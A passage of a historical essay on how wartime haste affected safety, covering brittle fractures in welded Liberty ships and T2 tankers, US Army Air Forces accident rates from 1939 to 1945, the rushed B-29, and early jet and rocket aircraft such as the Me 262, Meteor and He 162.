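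Even in cold steel, a crack has to start somewhere, usually at a notch, which can be any sharp corner or flaw that concentrates stress, including a flaw inside a weld. For an oval hole in a wide plate, the stress at the tip is 1 + 2a/b times the stress in the rest of the plate, where a is half the hole's length across the line of pull and b is half its width. A round hole triples the stress, and a slit ten times as long as it is wide multiplies it by 21. In warm steel, the metal at the tip deforms slightly and the surrounding metal takes up the load, but cold steel may crack first. The Liberty ship's cargo hatches had square corners, and Kiel University's *The Liberty Ships* identifies a hatch corner that coincided with a welded seam as a weak spot.

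Whether a crack then runs across the ship depends on its length, the stress and the steel. Under fracture mechanics, developed largely after the war, a crack of length 2a in a wide plate under stress σ will run once σ√(πa) exceeds the toughness of the steel, which falls as the steel gets colder. The longest crack the plate can tolerate is therefore proportional to 1/σ², so tripling the stress reduces that length to one ninth. Unless the load drops, a crack becomes easier to drive as it grows. In a riveted hull it soon reaches the edge of a plate and would have to start afresh in the next one, but a welded hull is effectively one sheet, so the crack can continue.

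People disagreed about whether locked-in stress was a fourth cause of the fractures. A weld shrinks as it cools while the cold plate around it resists, which leaves the metal along the weld in permanent tension. Bourneuf, citing a wartime inquiry, lists these stresses among the causes. The official Board of Investigation concluded in 1946 that they "do not contribute materially". In *Failures on Welded Ships*, Almen, an engineer at General Motors, nonetheless recommended ways to reduce harmful stresses of this kind. These views may conflict less than they seem to, because the tension is confined to a strip near the weld and balanced by compression elsewhere in the plate. It could therefore help start a short crack without doing much to drive a long one across a deck.

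The later break-up of the Capitan, a smaller T1 tanker, shows how several causes can combine. She broke in two in December 1948 while under tow from Savannah to Baltimore. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, examined the pieces for the US National Bureau of Standards. Something, perhaps a mooring post, had earlier dented a protective strip at the edge of the deck and left small cracks beside two welds. The cracks were old enough to have corroded, and they lay almost exactly where the raised forward part of the ship ended abruptly, which concentrated stress on them. On the day she broke, the air cooled from 69°F to 34°F in twelve hours while the sea stayed at nearly 80°F. The exposed edge of the deck grew brittle and shrank more than the warmer plating below, which added tension in a rough sea. The steel, the design and the workmanship had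 all met the American standards of the time.

### Bad welds or bad steel

Investigators first suspected the welding, and Kaiser's welders were easy to blame because most of the early cases came from Kaiser's yards. Inspectors did find faulty welds, along with a widespread shortcut called "slugging", in which a welder fills part of a joint with loose metal and welds over it. But in tests the slugged joints were, if anything, stronger than the approved kind.

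The cracks did not fit the theory either. They usually ran away from the welds and into the plates, and they appeared in ships of every type from every yard, especially in cold weather. Welded ships from British yards cracked less often. The record of the Bethlehem-Fairfield yard did favour the critics of welding, because it riveted part of each hull and had far fewer cracks. But some people suspected that Bethlehem, which also made steel, was sending its best plate to its own yard.

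The government set up the Board of Investigation at the Coast Guard's request in April 1943, three months after the Schenectady broke. The Board sent a questionnaire to the masters of American ships, and by the end of the month it knew of more than 100 incidents, 28 of them in the most serious class. The replies already suggested a link to low temperatures. The Board had asked crews for data, whereas the Bureau of Ordnance had responded to complaints about its torpedo by blaming the crews. Explaining the data took far longer. Plates from the cracked ships kept passing the standard tests, and no laboratory reproduced the cracking until 1944.

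British researchers compared a welded ship with a riveted sister ship in still water, and sent a ship to sea with orders for its master to sail through storms. They found that welded and riveted hulls bore much the same stresses. Riveted hulls were no better at carrying their load, but they were better at stopping cracks.

Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, led the British team that studied the steel. Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Constance Tipper* credits her with showing that the steel, not the welding, caused the fractures, and that the steel becomes brittle below a critical temperature. *Constance Tipper, the woman who explained why Liberty ships broke up* (2023) explains that she also related this behaviour to the steel's composition and microstructure. American ship steel contained less manganese in proportion to carbon than British steel, which made it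 more brittle at a given temperature. Some batches were brittle enough to crack in tropical waters.

Both the steel and the welding contributed to the fractures. Steel of that quality was acceptable in riveted ships, but it became dangerous once welding had joined the whole hull into one piece. Welds also created many of the notches. According to TWI, half of the fractures in T2 tankers began in welds away from any awkward design feature. A welded bridge at Hasselt in Belgium had broken up in cold weather in 1938, but specifications for ship steel still did not require toughness in the cold.

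### Repairs

Nobody could replace the steel in ships already at sea, so the retrofits dealt with the notches and the missing seams. Designers rounded the hatch corners. Repair crews cut long slots in the plating and riveted a strap over each one, so that a running crack would stop at the slot. About 1,000 existing Liberty ships received these crack arrestors. Many ships also got a gunwale bar, a riveted joint between the deck and the side. Officials tightened weld inspection and changed the ballast-loading instructions.

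The repairs seem to have worked. UNC Charlotte reports that no ship with a gunwale bar ever failed in service. The Board's counts are roughly consistent with this. An earlier review of 2,993 ships found 20 complete fractures of the main deck. By 1946 the Board had added 1,701 ships to the review and found only four more such fractures. Some of that drop must reflect better steel and workmanship in newer ships, and the end of wartime sailing.

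Rear Admiral Ellis Reed-Hill, chairman of the committee that carried on the research after the war, called the riveted straps "only a defensive solution" in the letter that accompanies Williams and Meyerson's report. Improving the steel took longer. By the early 1950s engineers were using a benchmark of 15 foot-pounds, or 20 joules, in the Charpy test. A brittle fracture seemed unlikely to start in a ship plate above the temperature at which the plate absorbed that much energy. Later research showed that some alloys and heat treatments needed a higher figure.

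### What the Board counted

The U.S. Navy's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947), dated July 1946, covers 4,694 welded merchant ships. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) reprints the report's conclusions, and the lecture notes *1952 T2 tanker fracture off Cape Cod* give the breakdown of the casualties.

| Outcome | Ships | Share of 4,694 |
|---|---|---|
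| Any fracture | 970 | 20.7 percent |
| Complete fracture of the main deck | 24 | 0.51 percent, or 1 in 196 |
| Lost | 8 | 0.17 percent, or 1 in 587 |

Four of the eight lost ships broke in two, and the crews abandoned the other four after fractures. Structural failures killed 26 people. Enemy action sank more than 25 times as many merchant ships in the last four months of 1939 alone.

Most of the other published figures count something different. Cushing gives 25 complete fractures because he includes a ship whose bottom fractured completely. UNC Charlotte lists 127 ships with "Class I" fractures, the most serious grade, and Sinclair lists 132 Class I failures. Both figures are nearly 3 percent of the ships, about five times the share whose decks broke right across, because a crack could be serious without crossing the whole deck. The gap between 127 and 132 may only reflect different cut-off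 dates or the difference between ships and incidents. Sinclair also reports 1,442 incidents on 972 ships, since some ships cracked repeatedly, and UNC Charlotte's figure of 2,504 is for individual fractures. In 1944 Time magazine reported serious failures in 62 of the 1,917 Liberty ships delivered by 1 February, or 3.2 percent. Counts like this left out tankers and came too early to include later winters.

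All these rates are per ship, but it would be better to measure them by time at sea. If the average ship had served for two years when the Board stopped counting, which is a guess, then 25 complete fractures in about 9,400 ship-years is roughly one per 375 ship-years. Conditions at sea also varied. American-built ships cracked more often in Soviet service, on colder routes, than under the American flag, and less often in British or Norwegian service. Elphick suspects that experienced officers handled their ships more gently in storms.

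The count stops in 1946, but the ships kept sailing. In February 1952 the T2 tanker Pendleton broke in half off Cape Cod. Her owners and inspectors had known about the type's weakness for nine years. Cushing, writing for a blog of the health organisation that Kaiser founded, notes that she had run aground the previous July and broke where the hull had struck the bottom. The book he is responding to emphasises an unrepaired three-way fracture from January 1951.

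### Did faster building cause more cracks?

Economists have long used the Liberty ship as a standard example of learning by doing, in which workers get faster simply through practice. Labour productivity in the programme rose by about 40 percent a year, and an early study found that each doubling of a yard's total output cut the hours per ship by 12 to 24 percent. Explaining these gains by practice assumes that the quality of the ships stayed the same, which Thompson doubted.

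In the *Journal of Political Economy*, Thompson (2001) compared the labour hours spent on each ship at the Calship yard in Los Angeles with a record of any fractures it later suffered. Ships that took fewer hours to build were more likely to develop serious fractures. Thompson blamed poor supervision and defective welding, which incentive payments for fast work encouraged. He concluded that the shipyards had gained part of their productivity at the expense of quality.

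Thompson's comparison of faster and slower work on the same design in the same yard is the most direct evidence in this case that haste caused cracks, but it isn't conclusive. Hours per ship fell as the war went on, so other changes over the same months, such as in the steel supply or the routes new ships sailed, could produce a similar pattern, and allowing for all of them is hard. On the other hand, ships built late in the programme had less time at sea in which to crack, which would tend to hide the effect Thompson found.

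His result also fits the Board's findings. UNC Charlotte, drawing on the historian Christopher Tassava, reports that the Board attributed 25 percent of the fractures to faulty workmanship, 20 percent to a mixture of workmanship and design, and 55 percent to designs so poor that perfect workmanship would hardly have helped. More careful welders would have made fewer notches, which might have prevented up to 45 percent of the fractures, but they could not have changed the square hatch corners or the brittle steel.

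More care need not have slowed production much, either. In his 1997 paper, Thompson attributes the large majority of Calship's productivity gains to new investment, such as bigger cranes, more welding equipment and more room for prefabrication. The damage from hurried welding was therefore probably avoidable, even in wartime.

Haste put the whole fleet at risk before anyone understood the steel. No one had planned a cold-weather test of notched plates, so none was cancelled to meet a deadline. If yards had moved from rivets to welds over ten years, the same steel would probably have cracked in the first few dozen hulls and prompted the same research. Instead, yards had delivered 1,917 Liberty ships by 1 February 1944, the year a laboratory first reproduced the cracking.

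## Aircraft lost outside combat, 1939 to 1945

Air force units log their flying hours, so their records, unlike the counts of cracked merchant ships, can be used to calculate accidents per flying hour. This makes it possible to tell whether rapid expansion raises that rate or only the total number of accidents.

The US Army Air Forces had 2,402 aircraft on hand in July 1939 and 79,908 five years later, according to its *Aircraft and Equipment*. Its *Personnel, Training and Crews* lists 22,387 people in 1939 and 2,372,292 in 1944. Nearly everyone who flew, taught or repaired aircraft in 1944 had therefore joined since the war began.

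### Losses at home and overseas

According to the Army Air Forces' statistical digest of December 1945, reprinted in the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Summaries for 1945-2005* (2011), accidents in the continental United States killed 14,903 people and wrecked 13,873 aircraft between December 1941 and August 1945. The digest counts as an accident any event in flight that caused a death, a major injury, or damage needing ten or more hours of labour to repair.

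RealClearHistory's *Sobering Stats* (2019) attributes the nearly 15,000 deaths to training, but the digest's count covers all Army flying at home, including transport and delivery flights. Mireles (2024), in *Fatal Army Air Forces Aviation Accidents in the United States, 1941-1945*, gives a slightly higher toll, more than 15,530, which includes people on the ground. He counts 7,100 aircraft, about half the digest's figure, presumably because he lists only fatal accidents.

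The overseas figures are harder to interpret. Tillman (2011), a historian of military aviation, gives 43,581 aircraft lost overseas, 22,948 of them on combat missions. The blog post *todays world war ii statistic* (2015), quoting Wikipedia's summary of official figures, gives 52,173 battle deaths and 25,844 deaths in aircraft accidents, more than half of them at home. The post is a weak source, but it agrees with the digest on the home share.

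| | Aircraft lost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Combat | 22,948 | 52,173 |
| Overseas, outside combat | 20,633 | about 10,900 |
| Accidents at home | 13,873 | 14,903 |

By this count, combat missions account for about 40 percent of the lost aircraft, and accidents for a third of the deaths. The rows don't separate the causes of loss cleanly. A bomber that crashed on the way to its target because an engine failed counts as lost on a combat mission, and the overseas losses outside combat probably include worn-out aircraft that units scrapped.

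Other air forces also lost many people and aircraft outside combat. RAF Bomber Command, which carried out Britain's bombing of Germany, lost about 55,500 aircrew, roughly 8,200 of them (15 percent) in accidents. That share is lower than the American one, but it excludes deaths in early flight training, which recruits did under other commands, often in Canada. *Operational losses in Pacific War*, a forum post, quotes the US Strategic Bombing Survey's estimate that Japan lost around 50,000 aircraft, more than 60 percent of them in training, delivery flights and other flying outside combat. Like the later figures for Iraq and Afghanistan, these shares do not measure safety.

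### The rate rose, then fell

The digest gives accidents per 100,000 flying hours for each fiscal year (July to June). Dividing the number of accidents by this rate gives the hours flown.

| Year to June | Hours flown (millions) | Accidents | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Aircraft wrecked per 100,000 hours | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 0.3 | 468 | 144 | 11 | 47 | 52 |
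| 1940 | 0.9 | 478 | 51 | 5 | 11 | 90 |
| 1941 | 2.2 | 1,304 | 58 | 5 | 10 | 199 |
| 1942 | 7.6 | 5,612 | 74 | 8 | 17 | 1,096 |
| 1943 | 22.4 | 15,652 | 70 | 8 | 17 | 4,209 |
| 1944 | 38.7 | 20,883 | 54 | 6 | 14 | 5,616 |
| 1945 | 25.7 | 10,798 | 42 | 5 | 13 | 3,719 |

(The rows for 1930 and 1940 include overseas flying. The others cover the continental United States only.)

Between 1940 and 1944 the yearly number of accidents grew 44-fold and the hours flown grew 41-fold, so almost all of the increase came from more flying. The accident rate rose by nearly half at first. The monthly rate peaked at 92 in December 1941 and had fallen to 37 by the autumn of 1944, well below the last peacetime figure.

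The choice of baseline can hide that early rise. TIME's *Army & Navy* column congratulated the Army because its accident rate in the first eight months of 1942 was slightly lower than the average for 1930 to 1940. The digest's figures agree, at about 74 accidents per 100,000 hours against a ten-year average of about 83. But the rate had fallen steeply during the 1930s, so the average was well above the rate when the air force began to expand. The 1942 rate was 45 percent higher than the 1940 rate of 51.

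Deaths per flying hour did not return to the pre-war level. Fatal accidents were about as frequent in the year to June 1945 as in 1940, but each killed an average of 2.7 people, up from 2.0. More of the flying was in large bombers, and fatal B-24 crashes killed nearly six people on average.

### Why the rates were high

TIME also reported that 20 of every 1,000 Army student pilots were dying in training, up from 13 before the war. As the force expanded, it had too few experienced instructors and unit commanders for so many newcomers, as the War Department had warned in its review of accidents in 1940. The department blamed 77 percent of that year's fatal accidents on human error and only 4 percent on faulty material, although badly designed cockpits often contributed to accidents attributed to "pilot error" in this period. RealClearHistory adds that many new pilots arriving overseas had to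 fly aircraft types they had little or no experience with.

The training aircraft themselves were not the deadliest. Trainers account for half of all accidents at home from 1942 to 1945, but for less than a quarter of the deaths. Pilots who had just moved on to combat aircraft faced much greater risks, as the home accident rates for some of the main types show:

| Aircraft | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Jan–Aug 1945 | Deaths, 1942–45 |
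|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced trainers | 78 | 64 | 43 | 44 | 1,888 |
| B-17 heavy bomber | 55 | 39 | 25 | 23 | 1,757 |
| B-26 medium bomber | 162 | 65 | 37 | 31 | 993 |
| B-29 very heavy bomber | – | 72 | 59 | 34 | 461 |
| P-38 fighter | 234 | 165 | 128 | 78 | 379 |
| P-40 fighter | 507 | 297 | 127 | 115 | 350 |
| P-47 fighter | 245 | 163 | 122 | 97 | 455 |

A fighter had one pilot and no one to correct his mistakes. It also made many short flights, each with a take-off and a landing, so part of the gap in accident rates between fighters and bombers comes from how exposure is measured. The gap would be smaller if accidents were counted per landing.

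The B-26 is better evidence of haste. The Army had ordered it from drawings, without a prototype, and its small wings made it land very fast. Its accident rate fell by more than three quarters in two years as instructors learned to teach pilots to fly it and the manufacturer enlarged the wings. But the rate for the P-40, an older and more thoroughly tested design, fell by as much. The overall rate can't have fallen only because the Army shifted its flying to safer types, since nearly every type became safer. Growing experience seems the most likely explanation.

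Weather killed both experienced and inexperienced crews. The National Park Service's *World War II Plane Crashes in National Parks* describes a B-24 that flew into a mountain on San Miguel Island, off California, under low cloud in July 1943. It hit at cruising speed, killing all twelve men aboard. Searchers did not find the wreck until the following March.

### The B-29

The Boeing B-29 comes closest to being a weapon the Army knowingly rushed. It was the largest American bomber of the war, with pressurised cabins and remotely controlled guns, and the Army wanted it for very long flights, eventually to Japan. Boeing had an order for 250 in 1941, more than a year before the first prototype flew on 21 September 1942. In the year to June 1942, before that flight, the Army authorised B-29s at an average of $897,730 each, three and a half times the price of a B-17, according to the price list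 in Army Air Forces.

The B-29's main weakness was its engine, the Wright R-3350, which was nearly as new as the aircraft. Each engine had 18 cylinders in two rows, and the front row blocked much of the air that should have cooled the rear. Overheated exhaust valves broke up inside the cylinders and caused fires. Parts of the engine's casing were made of magnesium alloy, which burns so fiercely that a fire could weaken the wing before the crew put it out.

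On 18 February 1943 an engine of the second B-29 prototype caught fire near Seattle. Eddie Allen, Boeing's chief test pilot, tried to return to the company's airfield, but the fire spread into the wing and the aircraft crashed into a meat-packing plant. All eleven men aboard and about twenty people on the ground died. Allen had been running the flight tests, and his death delayed them by months.

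Factories delivered 92 B-29s in 1943 and another 171 in the first three months of 1944, before testing was finished. Engineers were still changing the design, so new aircraft went straight from the production line to modification centres. In March 1944 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, visited Kansas to see the first B-29 wing leave for India and learned that none of its bombers was ready for combat. The service had enough aircraft, with 235 B-29s at the end of that month. Arnold ordered an emergency drive, later nicknamed the Battle of Kansas. Mechanics and factory workers from Boeing's Wichita plant changed engines and fitted missing equipment, often outdoors in snow, and had about 150 bombers ready by mid-April.

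The crews were also underprepared. According to Tillman, the wing's original pilots were supposed to have 400 hours in multi-engined aircraft, but the Army could not find enough who did, and only a tenth had served overseas. On the wing's first combat mission, to Bangkok on 5 June 1944, five of the 98 bombers that took off were lost, none to enemy fire.

Tillman thinks the B-29 was "too urgently needed to stand down for mere safety reasons", and cites its average of 40 accidents per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 30 for the B-17 and 35 for the B-24. These averages understate the difference because the B-29's covers only the last two years of the war, when flying had become safer, while the older bombers' averages start in 1942. In 1944, the B-29 had about 14 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in the United States, compared with about 10 for the B-24 and 4 for the B-17.

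In 1944 and 1945 the B-29 had 60 fatal accidents in the United States, which killed 415 people. At the B-24's rates for the same years it would have had about 40, and at the B-17's about 20, a difference of roughly 100 to 300 deaths. Some of those deaths would have happened anyway, since any new bomber has a bad first year, and the B-17 and B-24 had accident rates of 55 and 75 in 1942. But the estimate leaves out losses overseas, where heavily loaded B-29s put the most strain on their engines.

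The Army flight-tested the B-29 while it was in production, accepting that it would have to rebuild aircraft it had already paid for.

### How much of the toll was due to haste

The simplest way to separate haste from ordinary danger is to apply a pre-war accident rate to the hours flown in the war. A single year is a shaky baseline because there were so few accidents, so it is better to pool the three years to June 1940. In that time the Army had 116 fatal accidents in about 2.3 million hours, or 5.1 per 100,000. It then flew about 96 million hours at home between December 1941 and August 1945:

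- expected fatal accidents: 96 million ÷ 100,000 × 5.1 ≈ 4,900
- actual fatal accidents: 6,039
- excess: about 1,150, or 19 percent of the total

The same calculation also gives 19 percent for wrecked aircraft, but 42 percent for deaths. More than half of the excess in deaths comes from the larger number of people killed in each crash, and haste does not explain the large crews. The pooled baseline rests on only 116 accidents, so chance alone could put the true excess anywhere from about 3 to 33 percent.

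The calculation also assumes that flying would have become no safer without the war. If the fatal accident rate had kept falling as fast as it did between 1930 and 1940, the expected number drops to about 3,400 and the excess rises to 44 percent. That is probably too high, because the fatal rate had hardly changed since 1937. An excess of around a fifth to a third seems a fair estimate of the effect of expanding so quickly. Most of that excess came from inexperienced people, and a smaller part came from faults in rushed aircraft.

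The remaining deaths came from the ordinary danger of flying at the time and the enormous number of hours flown. Flying had been even more dangerous a generation earlier. In the First World War, according to the thesis *Quite Young Limbs That Bled*, the Army's Air Service was the only American arm in which more men died violently outside combat than in it. A baseline from just after 1945 would be misleading because the first jets had accident problems of their own, but later figures show how much room for improvement there was. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* puts serious accidents in all the American armed forces at about 4.3 per 100,000 hours in 1975 and 1.5 in 1995. These are accidents involving deaths or extensive damage. The wartime definition was different, so the closest comparison is with the 15 aircraft that the Army wrecked at home for every 100,000 hours of wartime flying. At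 the 1975 rate, the same 96 million hours would have produced about 4,100 serious accidents instead of 13,873 wrecks. Wartime commanders could not have achieved that rate by waiting a few more months.

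## Early jet and rocket aircraft, 1941 to the 1950s

Nearly all the aircraft in the American wartime accident records had piston engines, which engineers had been refining for four decades. Jet and rocket aircraft had no such history when Britain and Germany put them into service in 1944, and they crashed often. Much of the danger must have come from the technology itself, because air forces kept losing many jets for more than a decade after the war, though wartime haste may well have contributed.

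### Why turbine blades set the life of the engine

A turbojet compresses incoming air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backward, which pushes the aircraft forward. On its way out, the gas spins a turbine, a bladed wheel that drives the compressor through a shaft.

A jet engine's turbine blades sit in hot gas the whole time the engine runs, whereas a piston engine's cylinders get cool air between explosions. Rotation also pulls the blades outward, away from the wheel. At 8,700 revolutions a minute, the full speed of the German Jumo 004, a piece of metal 30 centimetres from the shaft pulls outward with about 25,000 times its weight. Hot metal under a steady pull stretches slowly until it cracks, which engineers call creep, and a small rise in temperature greatly shortens a blade's life. The alloys that resist creep best contain a lot of nickel. Every hour at full power uses up some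 of a blade's life, so an air force sets a number of running hours after which mechanics must remove and overhaul the engine.

### The Jumo 004

The engine firm Junkers aimed for the simplest jet it could design, even if that meant lower performance. Its Jumo 004 first ran in the autumn of 1940, and in July 1942 two of them powered the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter on its first flight on jets alone. These early engines used nickel, cobalt and molybdenum freely, and Germany could not spare enough of those metals for mass production. Junkers had begun a second version, the 004B, soon after the first ran.

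*The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons* (2018), a review essay by the historian Lutz Budrass, explains that the 004B's turbine blades were at first made of Tinidur, an alloy with 30 percent nickel, and only later of Cromadur, which had none. Neither resisted heat as well as the British alloy Nimonic, which by his figures was about half nickel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) says that the 004B contained no nickel or cobalt and only five pounds of chromium, but the Tinidur blades mean that can't be true of every engine.

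Junkers made up for some of the difference by cooling the blades. Workers folded and welded sheet metal into hollow blades, and air from the compressor flowed through them. The combustion chambers were mild steel coated with aluminium. The new engine was 100 kilograms lighter than the old one and took about 700 hours of labour to build, compared with 3,000 for a conventional piston engine.

On 25 May 1943 Erhard Milch, who ran German aircraft procurement, decided to mass-produce the Junkers 004 jet engine. According to minutes that Budrass cites, his head of engine development assured him that it was more mature than any piston engine. Junkers was already building the factories before the 004B had flown. Later that year the turbine blades began to break, and Junkers could not work out why. In December Max Bentele, a vibration specialist from the rival Heinkel jet project, found that the engine,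 within its normal range of speeds, was shaking the blades at their natural frequency, the one at which they vibrate most strongly. Junkers made the blades a millimetre shorter and more tapered, which raised that frequency, and cut the engine's top speed from 9,000 to 8,700 revolutions a minute.

Full production therefore had to wait until 1944. Junkers built 234 engines in the second quarter of that year and 894 in the third. Air & Space Forces Magazine blames the Me 262's late arrival largely on Hitler, who ordered Messerschmitt to turn the fighter into a bomber and later changed his mind. His order may have delayed the aircraft by some months, but few engines were available for it until the spring of 1944 anyway.

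In service the 004B needed an overhaul after about 25 hours, though some accounts give as few as 10 or as many as 50. Its compressor took several seconds to change speed, so if the pilot pushed the throttle forward too fast, the extra fuel arrived before the extra air. This overheated the blades, or disrupted the flow through the compressor and put out the flame, which pilots call a flameout. Near the ground there was seldom time to relight the engine. An Me 262 on its landing approach could not accelerate quickly enough to escape an attack, and Allied fighter pilots learned to wait for it there.

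### Was a 25-hour engine good enough?

The Germans accepted such a short engine life because their fighters did not last long either. A German study in 1942 found that the average Bf 109 on the eastern front flew 65 hours before it was lost or wrecked beyond repair, and the average Fw 190 in the west only 25. The air ministry still required engines to run 100 hours between overhauls, but the study led it to relax quality standards across the industry.

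The averages make the case for short-lived engines look a little better than it was. If aircraft are lost at random after an average of 65 hours, about two thirds are still flying at 25 hours and need new engines. Junkers could supply them, because it built far more engines than the Me 262 force used. A 004B thrown away after 25 hours would have taken 28 hours of factory labour for every hour it ran. A piston engine that took 3,000 hours to build and ran for 100 would have taken 30. But the Me 262 had two engines, and by the end of the war BMW was building some piston engines in 1,250 hours. On this rough reckoning, the short-lived jet saved little labour per hour flown. It did save scarce metal, and it gave Germany a fighter about 70 miles an hour faster than the best Allied piston-engined types.

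Historians disagree about how dangerous the engine was. Giffard (2016), in *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, argues that Germany turned to jets as a cheaper replacement for piston engines. Mark Russell's review of the book for the RAF repeats her judgements that the German engines were "dangerous", that "routine flights were often fatal" and that about a third of the engines never entered service because of poor quality. Budrass thinks she badly underrates the engine. He writes that she has no reliable evidence that Junkers sacrificed safety to production, and that a page she cites for catastrophic failures doesn't mention any.

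His objection to the citation is serious, but the praise he quotes from May 1943 can't show that the engine was safe either, because the blades started to break months later. Strict replacement at 25 hours also doesn't prevent failures at 10 hours. A count of engine failures per flying hour in Me 262 units would settle the argument, but neither historian uses one.

The factories caused far more deaths than the engine did. Slave labourers built the underground sites where much of the production took place, and Budrass estimates that thousands died during construction.

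### The Welland

Britain's first production jet engine, the Welland, came from a design by Frank Whittle, an RAF officer whose first jet aircraft flew on 15 May 1941. The government gave production of the engine, then called the W2B, to the Rover car company because the established aero-engine firms were too busy. Jones (2013), in *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet*, defends Rover against the usual charge of slowness because the company had an incomplete design, young and inexperienced staff, and no suitable factory until the middle of 1941. Early turbine blades failed, and blades made of the alloy Nimonic were not available until May 1942. The engine also suffered from surging (a breakdown of airflow through the compressor), bearing failures and splitting combustion chambers. Rover was partly to blame for the delay, since it took almost two years to adopt Whittle's proposed five-degree twist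 in the turbine blades, which finally gave the engine its designed thrust.

Rolls-Royce took over in the spring of 1943. Before accepting an engine, the British authorities required a type test, a long run on a test bench at a set power. The Welland passed a 100-hour type test in April 1943, according to All-Aero's *Rolls-Royce RB193 / MAN Turbo RB193 / Bristol Siddeley RB193*, a web page mainly about a later engine. Some reference works give the type test as 500 hours, which may include later running. The Welland entered service with an overhaul life of 180 hours according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *The Whittle/Rover W2B*, or 150 according to Russell. Its successor, the Derwent, had an extra margin because it passed its 100-hour test at 2,000 pounds of thrust but was rated at only 1,800 for its first flights in a Meteor, according to the RAF Museum's *Rolls-Royce Derwent*.

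| | Jumo 004B | Welland |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust | 1,980 lb | 1,600 lb |
| Weight | about 1,650 lb | 850 lb |
| Turbine blades | Hollow, air-cooled, little or no nickel | Nimonic, a nickel alloy |
| Hours between overhauls | about 25 | 150 to 180 |
| Number built | more than 5,000 | 167 |
| Aircraft | Me 262 | Gloster Meteor |

Germany lacked the metals for durable jet engines, so it accepted a short engine life to get a fast fighter in 1944. Britain kept its engines longer-lived and accepted a slower aircraft in very small numbers. The first Meteors were close to 100 miles an hour slower than the Me 262. They went into action on 27 July 1944 against V-1 flying bombs, which flew straight and could not return fire, and destroyed thirteen. Britain could accept this because its piston fighters were already good and its firms were looking ahead to the post-war market.

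The British engine wasn't finished either. Jones notes that its design was not "frozen" until July 1944, the month the Meteor first went into action. The two countries seem to have differed more in their access to nickel and how badly they needed a new fighter than in their patience.

### The Me 163 and the He 162

Germany fielded two other aircraft that were far more dangerous to their pilots. The Messerschmitt Me 163, a small rocket-powered interceptor, burned two liquids that ignite on contact, so its engine needed no spark, but any leak that let them meet could blow up the aircraft. T-Stoff was about 80 percent hydrogen peroxide, and C-Stoff contained hydrazine and methanol. T-Stoff could also set clothing alight and burn flesh, and the aircraft carried some of it in tanks beside the pilot.

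The Me 163's rocket ran for about seven and a half minutes at full power, after which the pilot had to glide home and land on the first attempt. To save weight, the aircraft took off on a wheeled dolly, which the pilot dropped once airborne, and landed on a skid. A rough landing could injure the pilot's spine or set off the propellant left in the tanks. Take-off was little safer, and on 30 December 1943 the test pilot Josef Pöhs died after the dolly he had dropped bounced off the ground and hit his aircraft.

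Me 163s shot down between 9 and 18 Allied aircraft, and about 10 Me 163s were lost in combat. A widely repeated breakdown attributes 80 percent of Me 163 losses to take-offs and landings, 15 percent to fire or loss of control in the air, and 5 percent to the enemy. If 10 combat losses were 5 percent, total losses would be 200 of the roughly 370 built, which looks high for an aircraft that flew so little. The exact percentages are doubtful, but accidents certainly destroyed many more Me 163s than combat did.

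The Heinkel He 162 is a clear case of haste among the early jets. Heinkel conceived it in September 1944 as a cheap single-engine jet fighter with largely wooden wings, and it first flew on 6 December. During that flight the glue on a nose-wheel door gave way and the pilot, Gotthold Peter, had to land. Four days later he flew the same aircraft in front of Nazi officials. The glue failed again, this time in the wing. An aileron, a hinged surface that controls roll, tore off, and Peter died in the crash.

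Allied bombers had destroyed the factory that made the adhesive film the designers intended to use. The substitute was acidic and ate into the wood. Investigators also found that the wing needed strengthening, but test flights continued with the existing design because the schedule was so tight. No one paused the programme to follow up a clear warning from the first flight.

About sixty He 162s reached service. The one fighter wing that flew them in the last weeks of the war lost 13 aircraft and 10 pilots. The enemy shot down only two of the aircraft, and flameouts and structural failures destroyed most of the others.

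### The P-80

The American P-80 never fought in the Second World War, so its losses come entirely from testing, demonstrations and deliveries. Lockheed started work on it in 1943. Three of its fatal accidents are well documented:

| Date | Pilot | Place | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 1944 | Milo Burcham, Lockheed's chief test pilot | Burbank, California | Main fuel pump failed after take-off; nobody had briefed him on a newly fitted emergency pump |
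| 28 January 1945 | Major Frederic Borsodi | Burtonwood, England | Engine fire in flight |
| 6 August 1945 | Major Richard Bong | Near Burbank | Main fuel pump failed on take-off; the emergency pump was not on |

Burcham's successor, Tony LeVier, nearly died on 20 March 1945 when part of the turbine broke loose in flight and cut off the tail. He parachuted out but broke his back.

Bong had shot down 40 Japanese aircraft, more than any other American pilot, but had flown the P-80 for only about four hours. He climbed out of the falling aircraft too low for his parachute to open. Investigators concluded that he had probably forgotten to switch on the emergency pump. Pilots had to remember to do this during take-off, the busiest part of the flight, and needed the emergency pump only because the main pump could still fail, as it had for Burcham nearly ten months earlier. The Army grounded the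 P-80 after Bong's death.

### Jet losses in peacetime

Flying did not become safe as soon as the war ended. The US Air Force had about 44 major accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 1947, roughly the rate the Army had recorded at home in the last year of the war. The rate fell to about 17 by 1955, though the definitions changed somewhat over the years. If war had been the main cause of early jet and rocket accidents, they should have become rare after 1945. These figures are a weak test of that because they cover all aircraft, and most of the force still flew on piston engines in 1947.

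The RAF lost 890 Gloster Meteors in accidents and other mishaps over the type's career, and about 450 pilots died. In 1953 alone it lost 145, nearly three a week. Gloster and its partners built 3,947 Meteors, some of them for other countries, so the RAF lost well over a fifth of those it received.

Several of the Meteor's dangers came from how jets flew, and unreliable engines don't explain most of its accidents. Its engines had always had a long overhaul life, which is a poor guide to an aircraft's safety. The Meteor burned fuel so fast that a flight lasted less than an hour, and pilots who got lost or met bad weather ran out. Its engines were far apart on the wings, so if one stopped at low speed, the thrust of the other could swing the aircraft out of control. The RAF made pilots practise for this by shutting an engine down, and by many accounts the practice killed more of them than real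 engine failures did. Early Meteors had no ejection seats, and it was hard to climb out of a jet at speed. A longer type test on a bench would not have revealed all these dangers.

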